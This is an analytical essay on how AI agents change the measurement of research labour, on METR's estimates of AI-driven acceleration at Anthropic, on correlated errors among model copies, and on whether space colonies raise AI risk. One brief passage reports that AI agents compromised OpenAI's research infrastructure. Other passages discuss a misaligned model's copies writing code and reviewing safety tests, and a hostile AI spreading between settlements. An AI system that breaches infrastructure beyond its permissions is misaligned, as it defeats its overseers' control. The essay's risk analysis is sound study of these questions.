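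The effect of a refusal also depends on which country refuses. A small country that imports its chips would struggle to stay out, because the draft agreement would cut off chip sales to countries that didn't join. The United States and China would be much harder to pressure. Scher and Thiergart argue that concentrating compute helps because fewer governments then have to take part, but it also makes each of those governments' participation more important.

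Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the rules elsewhere, the next developer might need a couple of years to catch up. So although an agreement between the two governments could cover most of the world's AI chips at first, it would soon depend on countries that have less than a fifth of them.

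## What does headcount mean when AI writes most of the code?

Headcount was a fair measure of how much AI research was going on when people did nearly all of it. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at Anthropic, and OpenAI's researchers were running *AI agents*, systems that carry out multi-step tasks mostly on their own, for more hours than they worked themselves. A company can now add research labour by buying computing power instead of hiring, so headcount is a poorer measure than it was.

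### How many people there are

The best staff figures come from Anthropic, which had to publish them before selling shares to the public. Its registration statement lists about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Its staff therefore grew about 2.7-fold a year.

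Many of those people sell AI rather than build it. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) sorted the jobs that AI companies were advertising in early March 2026.

| Company | Sales-related share of adverts a year earlier | Sales-related share in March 2026 | Research share in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 17% | 31% | 12% |
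| OpenAI | 18% | 28% | 7% |

A job advert shows who a company wants to hire, not who already works there, and it can lead to ten hires or none. Anthropic would have about 640 researchers if 12% of its whole staff did research. The real number is probably higher, because the surge in sales hiring is recent and some engineers outside the research category presumably work on the models.

Equally recent headcounts for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the main Chinese developers are hard to find, and they would be hard to compare. Anthropic's total includes sales staff, but a count of DeepMind's staff would leave them out because Google's existing sales organisation handles the Gemini models. OpenAI uses "researcher" for anyone in its research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure. The nearest thing to a count of the people who build the strongest systems is Scher and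 colleagues' rough estimate of 5,000 technical staff across the top AI companies. Anthropic alone now has more employees than that, though not all of them are technical.

### Code and running time

Anthropic also reported in its filing that Claude, its AI model, wrote 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, and that its average engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024, according to a Barron's article in Mint. In June, Anthropic had reported only an eightfold increase per engineer, though it was comparing with 2021 to 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent of its merged code*.

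The two September figures probably measure different things. If both measured the same thing, the 10% that Claude didn't write would be 4.5 times everything an engineer produced in 2024. Engineers with an AI to write their code are unlikely to type 4.5 times as much by hand. The 90% is probably a share of contributions, which can be one line long or a thousand, while the 45-fold rise is in the amount of code.

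Neither figure measures research progress. An AI may use 500 lines where a careful programmer would use 50, and the program may run an experiment that fails. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

Even when AI writes good code, it speeds up only part of an engineer's job. Suppose an engineer spends half her time writing code and half choosing experiments, waiting for results and talking to colleagues. If the coding becomes 45 times faster and nothing else changes, she finishes the same work 1.96 times as fast. Even if the coding took no time, she would be only twice as fast.

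OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses a different measure. It adds up how long agents ran across the research organisation and counts every eight hours as one *agent-workday*. By mid-August there were 3.1 agent-workdays for each workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this means 24.8 hours of agent time for each eight-hour human day, including the time of agents started by other agents. That is roughly equivalent to one agent running day and night for each researcher, on average.

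At the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day, while the top tenth used more than $7,000.

An agent may get much more or much less done in an hour than a person would. It might write a program in ten minutes that would take a person all day, or spend all night on an approach that a person would have abandoned after a few hours. OpenAI found that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Agents also did very little of the high-level planning.

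Even so, the agents seem to be useful. Researchers ask one another for technical help less often, and one team has stopped holding help sessions because agents now solve many of the problems. In August, OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, but they also had much more compute, so agents can't account for the whole increase.

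### How much faster research is going

A more direct test is whether the models themselves are improving faster. Four researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic trying to find out, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

They used Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many tests. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's overall estimate was a doubling, but that it thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI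 accounted for about 80% of it.

The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses this to estimate that AI alone makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. This follows if the effects of the different causes multiply, since 2^0.8 is 1.74.

They point out that this is a much bigger effect than making every employee 1.7 times as productive. Suppose half of AI progress comes from training with more compute and half from better methods, and that AI speeds up only the methods. For total progress to be 1.7 times as fast, methods must improve 2.4 times as fast. With a labour weight of 0.67 and a λ of 0.75, the more optimistic values from the earlier discussion of research staff, that would take nearly six times as much research labour. With the pessimistic values, a weight of one third and a λ of 0.2, it would take about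 500,000 times as much. That is absurd, so either the pessimistic values don't describe AI companies, or AI helps in ways that extra staff would not, or METR's estimate is too high.

The available estimates differ partly because they measure different things.

| Whose estimate | What it measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff, October 2026 | Their own productivity with AI, compared with working without it | About 12 times |
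| METR, October 2026 | Pace of model improvement, from all causes | About 2 times (1.3 to 3) |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | The part of that pace due to AI | About 1.7 times |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Speed of its AI research, compared with working without AI | Less than 2 times |
| Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher | Speed-up he had expected in 2026 | 1.15 to 1.3 times |

The August figure comes from a risk report described by Benzinga (2026), and Greenblatt's figure comes from thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

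The staff figure deserves the least weight. It comes from informal polls on the company's Slack, and METR considered the answers very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and the framing of its questions. Even a real twelvefold gain for one person wouldn't make the company twelve times as fast, because everyone still shares the same chips.

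Sceptics had already doubted a much smaller number. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* concluded that Claude Mythos Preview was very unlikely to be as useful to Anthropic as having all its technical staff do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking.

A sceptical estimate for late 2026 could start from the bottom of METR's range. If progress is only 1.3 times as fast as before and AI causes 80% of the acceleration, AI alone makes progress about 1.23 times as fast, which is within the range Greenblatt had expected. There are decent reasons to prefer a low estimate. METR's index covers well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned progress on messier tasks may not have sped up. Progress from 2023 to 2025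 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is reasonable, but it leaves everyone else relying on METR's judgement. METR, which saw the private data, was more worried than the public had reason to be. It thought Anthropic's August report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

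So AI is probably speeding up research at Anthropic by much less than its employees think, but by more than most forecasters expected. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated when a company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly earlier dates. Even the most aggressive version of their model then gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November.

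In November they concluded that AI able to replace the best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. METR's report was the biggest reason for the change. The forecast therefore isn't separate evidence that the speed-up is real, and it would be considerably weaker if METR had overestimated the speed-up.

### More labour without more people

At OpenAI's August ratio, there are 3,100 agent-workdays for each day that 1,000 researchers work. If the company buys enough compute to run ten times as many agents, that rises to 31,000. The headcount is still 1,000, so the formula that counts only people gives the same ten-year risk of 9.5%.

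The next table shows what happens if the hazard depends on total effort instead. The result depends heavily on how much human work an agent-workday is worth, which OpenAI hasn't measured.

| Human workdays that one agent-workday is worth | Effort with 3,100 agent-workdays | Ten-year risk | Effort with 31,000 agent-workdays | Ten-year risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,031 | 9.8% | 1,310 | 12.3% |
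| 0.1 | 1,310 | 12.3% | 4,100 | 33.6% |
| 1 | 4,100 | 33.6% | 32,000 | 95.9% |

If each agent does very little work, counting people is still a good approximation. If each does a tenth of what a person does in a workday, buying the extra agents has the same effect as tripling the staff. The table probably exaggerates the effect of the largest increases, because the limits on dividing up research apply to agents as well as people.

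Agent use can also grow much faster than headcount. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use was recently doubling about every month. At that rate it would rise tenfold in a little over three months, while Anthropic's staff, growing 2.7-fold a year, would need more than two years. The doubling can't last long, because another year of it would take the median researcher's use from $600 a day to about $2.5 million a day.

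A defender of the headcount claim could count AI agents as extra workers. This keeps the sensible part of the claim, that more effort means more risk. But the total would then depend on chips, electricity and how good the agents are, so two companies with the same number of employees could have totals that differ tenfold.

It would also undo one advantage of splitting people up. In an earlier example, a dangerous project needed 300 people pooling their work, so ten separate teams of 100 were each too small. If an agent-workday is worth a tenth of a human one, the August ratio gives a team of 100 the effort of 131 people, which is still too little. With ten times as many agents, the team would have the effort of 410 people, and each of the ten teams could build the dangerous system.

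What the agents work on matters as much as how many there are. OpenAI hopes that automated researchers will also do safety research, but it doesn't assume that safety will keep pace. If agents are better at tasks with a clear score, they may help capability research more, since capability is often easier to test than safety. Suppose powerful AI is ten years away without agents, and agents make capability research twice as fast and safety research 1.2 times as fast. If nobody changes jobs, the AI arrives in five years, with only 60% as much safety work done as there would have been after ten years without agents.

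At OpenAI, people still decide which results to pursue and whether to scale, pause or release a system. As long as that remains true, a company with 31,000 agent-workdays a day is still one group making one decision.

### Where the labour is

AI agents run in data centres, which are easier to find than researchers, while the people directing them could be almost anywhere with an internet connection. Anthropic's filing lists an address on Market Street in San Francisco as its principal executive offices, which the Barron's article describes as a mail drop popular with start-ups. The company does have real offices, but an inspector who wanted to know how much research it was doing would learn more by examining its chips than by visiting its offices.

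The inspector would still have to work out what the chips were doing. The model that helps Anthropic's engineers also writes code for paying customers, and from outside the building both uses look like the same servers running the same software. The inspector could tell them apart using the company's internal records, and so would need access to those as well as to the site.

Agents are also easier to spread across sites than a large training run, because two agents working on different programs may hardly need to communicate. A company could run its research labour in many small data centres, or move it to another country in an afternoon, without relocating any employees. This labour is easy to locate today because chips are concentrated in big sites, but the work doesn't require that concentration.

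A developer can stop its AI agents' work centrally, whereas human researchers who are sent home can keep thinking about the problem. After discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure in July, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used to train them, and the compute in use for that training fell sharply.

Narrower restrictions are less effective. On 7 August, OpenAI confined its new Astra model to more secure research environments because early evidence suggested that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the chips allocated to training experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59%. But researchers used the freed chips for other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. This suggests that a rule against one kind of AI research will mostly redirect effort to other kinds unless it also limits the total.

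### Do copies count as separate researchers?

Forecasts of automated research often treat each running copy of a model as a worker. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* describes a scenario in which 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, replace every researcher at an AI company. Each researcher is thus replaced by the equivalent of 900 workers, or 900,000 for a company of 1,000 researchers. A comment on Interconnects, a blog about AI, sets out an argument in which a fifth of a company's compute runs 200,000 copies at 40 times human speed, equivalent to about 8 million workers.

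This way of counting is reasonable for a list of separate tasks. A thousand copies can write a thousand different programs, and it doesn't matter that the same model wrote them all.

Counting each copy of an AI as a person is a bad way of counting when the task is to catch mistakes. All copies have the same trained parameters, so they share the same gaps in knowledge and biases in judgement. Suppose a reviewer misses a dangerous flaw 20% of the time. Three independent reviewers would all miss it only 0.8% of the time. But if half of that 20% comes from a blind spot that all copies share, three copies, or even a thousand, would all miss the flaw about 10% of the time.

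The same problem affects averages. If any two copies' errors have a correlation of r, then averaging the judgements of n copies is only as accurate as averaging this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

A thousand copies are equivalent to about ten independent judges if r is 0.1, but only about two if r is 0.5, and in that case adding another million copies would barely change the number.

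These correlations are illustrative. Copies of a model can start from different instructions, see different data and make random choices, so one copy may notice a bug that another missed. Human researchers aren't fully independent either, but their brains and experiences differ in ways that copies of one model don't, so their errors are probably less closely related.

Shared errors could make an AI workforce more dangerous than an equally productive human one. If a model had goals that its developers didn't intend, thousands of copies of it could be writing the code, running the safety tests and reviewing the results. A thousand human employees might include a few who were careless or malicious, but the others would have a fair chance of noticing.

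Using a competitor's model as the reviewer would help if the two models were different enough. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, and the Barron's article says these probably include other AI developers training their own models on Claude's answers. A model trained that way may pick up some of Claude's mistakes along with its skills, so even companies that share no staff, offices or management could end up with the same blind spots.

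## Would settlements on other planets raise the risk?

The forum commenter who thought space settlement could increase the risk from AI assumed that cheap spaceflight would come first, perhaps by centuries. In 2026 that order looks wrong. Starship, the rocket SpaceX hopes will carry settlers to Mars, reached orbit for the first time in September, though the company cut the flight short for safety (AP, 2026, *SpaceX's supersized Starship launches into orbit for the first time*). In November SpaceX caught a returning upper stage for the first time, but it has yet to show that it can quickly fly the same rocket again (Wall, 2026, *What's next for SpaceX's Starship after epic Flight 15 chopsticks catch?*).

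Elon Musk also put Mars second in February, when he said SpaceX would first build a city on the Moon. He thought this could take less than ten years, compared with more than twenty for a city on Mars, according to CNN's *Musk clips his Mars settlement ambition, aims for the moon instead* (2026). His dates tend to slip. He once proposed landing an empty craft on Mars by 2018 and later suggested 2022, according to Kelvey's *A Closer Look at SpaceX's Mars Plan*. Gottlieb's *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* (2023) cites an estimate that a colony able to feed a million people would take at least a century to build.

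The AI Futures Project thinks AI able to replace the best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027. Unless that forecast is wrong by decades, no Martian colony will affect who builds the first AGI, and a colony could add only to the risk from later systems. A long pause in AI development could allow a colony to be established before AGI is built. A distant colony might matter most in that case, because somebody would have to enforce the pause there.

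### A small colony on Mars

Musk's 80,000 colonists would come from Earth, so any AI researchers among them would move from Earth's workforce to the colony's. There might not be any. The top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff in a world of 8 billion people, so a random sample of 80,000 people would have about a 1 in 20 chance of including even one of them. The colonists wouldn't be a random sample, and a determined company could send a thousand engineers, but the first settlers would presumably spend most of their time on air, water and food.

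Compute would be harder to add than people. Every chip would have to come from Earth by rocket, so a government that wanted to limit AI on Mars could count the chips at the launch pad. Power would also be scarcer, because Mars is about 1.5 times as far from the Sun as Earth, so sunlight there is about 1/1.5², or 44%, as strong.

The AI hardware that SpaceX plans to put in space would orbit the Earth. Wall describes a planned constellation, Starmind, of one million satellites that would serve as AI data centres. Launching them all would add a million sites but no new groups, since SpaceX would control every satellite. Musk also wants the lunar city to manufacture satellites, according to BGR's *Elon Musk Has Shifted SpaceX's Focus From Its Mars Base*, so a settlement on the Moon might add compute long before one on Mars did.

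It is harder to say whether a Martian colony would make its own decisions about AI. At first it would rely on SpaceX, which has been an AI developer since it bought xAI in February, and settlers who depended on supply ships would have good reason to follow the company's instructions. SpaceX's influence would weaken once the settlers could feed themselves. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (JordanStone, 2025) describes an argument by the political scientist Daniel Deudney that a self-sustaining Martian colony would be the point of no return, because its culture would diverge from Earth's and nobody on Earth could control what it did. But the colony would probably still need chips from Earth long after it stopped needing food.

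If the colony did become independent and could build or release a dangerous system, it would count as one more group. In the earlier model of the unilateralist's curse, going from five groups to six raises the chance that somebody takes a harmful action from 58% to 65%. The increase would be the same if the sixth group were a company in San Francisco.

### Minutes for a message, months for an inspector

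Mars is on average 225 million km away, according to SpaceX's *Mars & Beyond*, so a radio message takes about 12.5 minutes each way. A conversation with twenty questions and answers would last more than eight hours. That would be a nuisance for two researchers working out an idea together, but a paper or a piece of code would still arrive the same day, so researchers on Mars would be far less isolated than the Tasmanians were.

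The two planets might even train a model together. Suppose chips on each planet train their own copy for 100 steps of ten seconds each, then exchange results. They would compute for 1,000 seconds and sit idle for about 750 until the other planet's results arrived, so they would be in use 57% of the time. This assumes the radio link could carry that much data quickly, which would be a serious engineering problem.

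A philosophical defence of settling space, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, calls delays of minutes and hours "rather trivial". That seems right for messages, but people travel much more slowly. SpaceX expects the trip to Mars to take six months and NASA puts it at seven to ten, according to BGR. Ships can leave only every 26 months, when the planets line up.

If inspectors on Earth learned of a secret data centre on Mars just after a ship had left, they would have to wait 26 months for the next one and then travel for six months, arriving 32 months after the warning. Even 16 H100 chips, the most that MIRI's draft treaty allows outside a monitored site, could finish a banned training run eight months before the inspectors arrived.

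Inspectors could live in the colony and report a violation within minutes. If the colony's government then refused to act, governments on Earth could threaten to withhold supplies, but they couldn't send anyone to shut the machines down until the next launch window. Similarly, a Martian company racing to develop AI could tell its rivals on Earth within minutes that it had stopped work, but they would have to decide whether to believe it.

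### Could a colony be a refuge from AI?

The usual argument for settling Mars is that it would protect humanity. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *The goodness of being multi-planetary* argues that a disaster that could destroy one world would no longer threaten the whole species. The long trip would act as a quarantine against disease, and survivors on one planet could send help to the other.

The essay concedes that a malevolent AI would be unlikely to spare other settled worlds, but argues that spreading out would give people more time to respond. How much time depends on how the AI travels. If it sent weapons to Mars by rocket, the colonists could hear about the disaster on Earth within minutes and would have about six months to prepare. If it sent a copy of itself as data, the copy could arrive with the news. Between stars, a ship moving at half the speed of light would take 20 years to reach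 a settlement ten light-years away. A radio warning sent when the ship left would arrive ten years before it, but a transmitted AI would travel as fast as the warning.

In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord describes the risk from misaligned AI as almost completely correlated between planets, meaning that if it ruins one, it will probably ruin them all. Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, disagrees. An AI that travels as data needs somebody to receive it, and he expects some settlements to cut themselves off, for religious reasons or because they fear such an AI. They might use their own superintelligent AI to block incoming signals, or give up modern technology altogether. He also doubts that an AI would often send weapons after a few isolated settlers, and thinks the distance would favour the defenders if it did.

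Suppose there are ten settlements, each with a 10% chance of surviving a hostile AI on Earth. If their chances are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one survives. If the AI either hunts down every settlement or leaves them all alone, that chance is only 10%, the same as with a single settlement.

A reader of Rendall's post argued for the second number. Any AI able to wipe out humanity on Earth could probably do the same elsewhere in the Solar System, where people would depend on fragile habitats, and even today's spacecraft can reach Pluto in about ten years. An AI whose goal was to turn all available matter into computers would also have a motive. For nearby planets, this argument seems stronger than Rendall's, but his becomes more persuasive as settlements get more numerous and further apart.

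His proposed defence also adds a risk, because a settlement that protects itself with its own superintelligence has to build one, and nobody else can check the work if the settlement has cut off contact. If ten settlements did this and each had a 5% chance of getting it wrong, the chance that at least one created a new unfriendly AI would be about 40%. Settlements that gave up advanced technology wouldn't add this risk, but they would have little defence against a physical attack.

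Rendall was responding to the philosopher David Thorstad, who doubts that humanity is in a *time of perils*, a period of high existential risk that will be followed by much lower risk. The idea matters to people who want to protect the distant future, because if the risk stays high, there probably won't be much of a future to protect. Thorstad argues that settling space is unlikely to lower the risk enough.

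Suppose each century brings a 10% risk of a disaster confined to one planet and a separate 10% risk of an AI that kills people everywhere. The combined risk is 19% per century, and humanity lasts a little over five centuries on average. If settlements removed the first risk, the second would still limit the average to ten centuries. So settlement could end the time of perils only if something else reduced the risk from AI or if some settlements were beyond the AI's reach. Thorstad set the effects of AI aside in the paper that Rendall discusses, so his argument leaves this question open.

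### A hundred billion star systems

In an essay published on 18 June 2025, JordanStone argues that settling other stars would eventually be disastrous. Some catastrophes might spread across the whole galaxy, and with enough independent civilisations, at least one would almost certainly start such a catastrophe. Ord put the point more precisely in a comment the same day.

Ord's main example was vacuum collapse, a hypothetical event in which empty space changes to a more stable state and destroys everything in a bubble that grows at the speed of light. Nobody could defend against it, so each star system able to trigger it would endanger all the others. If people settled 100 billion systems, he wrote, their civilisation "would undergo 100 billion centuries worth of this risk per century".

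To keep the total risk below 1% a century, each system would have to keep its own below about 1 in 10 trillion. Ord thought humanity might reach 1% within a few centuries without great difficulty, but he was much less sure that anybody could reach 1 in 10 trillion. He had long wanted all settlements to share a constitution that would rule out attacks on one another. This might deal with hostility, but even well-meaning, cooperative settlements could still have accidents.

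In a second comment, Ord gave a simple model that includes the benefits of settlement too. Each planet has a chance p per century of destroying only itself and a chance q of destroying every planet. As long as one planet survives the century, its people can resettle the rest. With n planets, the chance of losing everything in a century is

1 − (1 − p^n)(1 − q)^n

Ord set p at 10% and q at one in a million. The last column of the table raises q to 1% to illustrate what might happen if each planet had a modest chance of building an AI that could destroy all the planets.

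| Planets | Risk per century, q = 1 in a million | Risk per century, q = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 6 | 0.0007% | 5.9% |
| 12 | 0.0012% | 11.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 63.2% | Almost 100% |

With Ord's numbers, six planets are safest, and humanity could settle about 100,000 before the risk returned to its one-planet level. With the higher value of q, two planets are safest, and twelve are already riskier than one. Settling a second planet greatly reduces the risk in both cases, because it protects humanity against disasters confined to the first.

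In this model, the risk depends on the number of planets, not the number of people. With Ord's numbers, the risk is 63% a century for a million planets with a billion people each, but 0.1% for a thousand planets with a trillion each, even though the total population is the same.

Ord was inclined to think that adding people wouldn't have the same effect as adding star systems. He argued that well-governed star systems aren't "just as weak as their most irresponsible or unlucky citizen", whereas the galaxy may be as weak as its most irresponsible or unlucky system. Doubling the number of people in one system therefore needn't double its risk, but doubling the number of independently governed systems might double the galaxy's, because any of them could decide not to prioritize safety.

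The argument that risk depends on the number of places rather than the number of people is convincing for dangers that require an enormous machine, because one government can refuse to build the machine on behalf of a trillion people as easily as a billion. It is much less convincing for anything that one resident could do at home. If one person could ever build an unfriendly AI at home, a planet's risk could grow with its population, and dividing the same people among more planets would make much less difference.

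Part of Ord's argument also concerns groups, because he uses the phrase "independently governed". A single government that really controlled a thousand systems could make one decision for all of them, but an experiment could still go wrong in any of the thousand unless the government allowed it in only one.

The model also assumes that each planet's risk is independent. One reader of the essay pointed out that nobody knows what kind of universe this is. JordanStone gives vacuum collapse a 50% chance of being physically possible. If it is impossible, even 100 billion systems can't cause it. By that estimate, the risk from vacuum collapse can't exceed 50%, however many systems people settle.

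For AI, it is uncertain whether one star system's AI could defeat everybody else's defences. JordanStone thinks that with advanced enough technology attackers would eventually win, and puts the chance that a superintelligence could end a galactic civilisation at 80%. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, thinks defence is more likely to have the advantage, because an attacker has to concentrate a lot of energy on a very small, distant target that the defenders can keep moving unpredictably.

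Powerful AI will also probably exist long before people settle other stars. JordanStone cites a median forecast of 2248 for the first interstellar mission with people on board. If AGI arrives first, people will settle the stars only if they have survived it, and they may have trustworthy AI to take with them. Another commenter suggested sending AI monitors with the settlers to enforce the law. That could keep a hundred billion settlements from each deciding independently, but if the monitors were all copies of one system, they would share its blind spots.

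Most of the settlements Ord suggests could never cause such a disaster. Some might contain only machines that collect energy. In others, people might live with simple technology, or inside virtual worlds from which they couldn't affect anything outside. Such a settlement would add a place, and perhaps billions of people, without adding a possible source of catastrophe.

### When distance itself matters

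Suppose a settlement openly spends 20 years building an unfriendly AI. Neighbours ten light-years away hear about it after ten years, and their reply takes another ten to arrive. If they live any further away, neither their objections nor any attempt to stop the project can arrive before the AI is finished. The reply to critics of space settlement places the serious dangers at delays of a thousand years or more. But whether a delay is dangerous depends on how long the project takes, and AI developers can train a model in months.

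An AI project that other settlements can't stop endangers them only if the AI it builds can reach them. Suppose ten settlements each have an independent 10% chance of building an unfriendly AI that can destroy only the settlement that built it. The chance that at least one settlement builds such an AI is 65%, but the chance that all ten are destroyed is 1 in 10 billion. If any one of those AIs could reach and destroy every settlement, the chance of losing everyone would also be 65%. Adding settlements makes an unfriendly AI more likely in both cases, but it makes extinction more likely only if the AI can reach every settlement.

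An unfriendly AI could probably reach people on Earth whether it was built there or on Mars. Mars would add danger because Earth might need 32 months to send someone to intervene, but only once the colonists had enough chips to build such an AI and could ignore Earth's orders without serious consequences.
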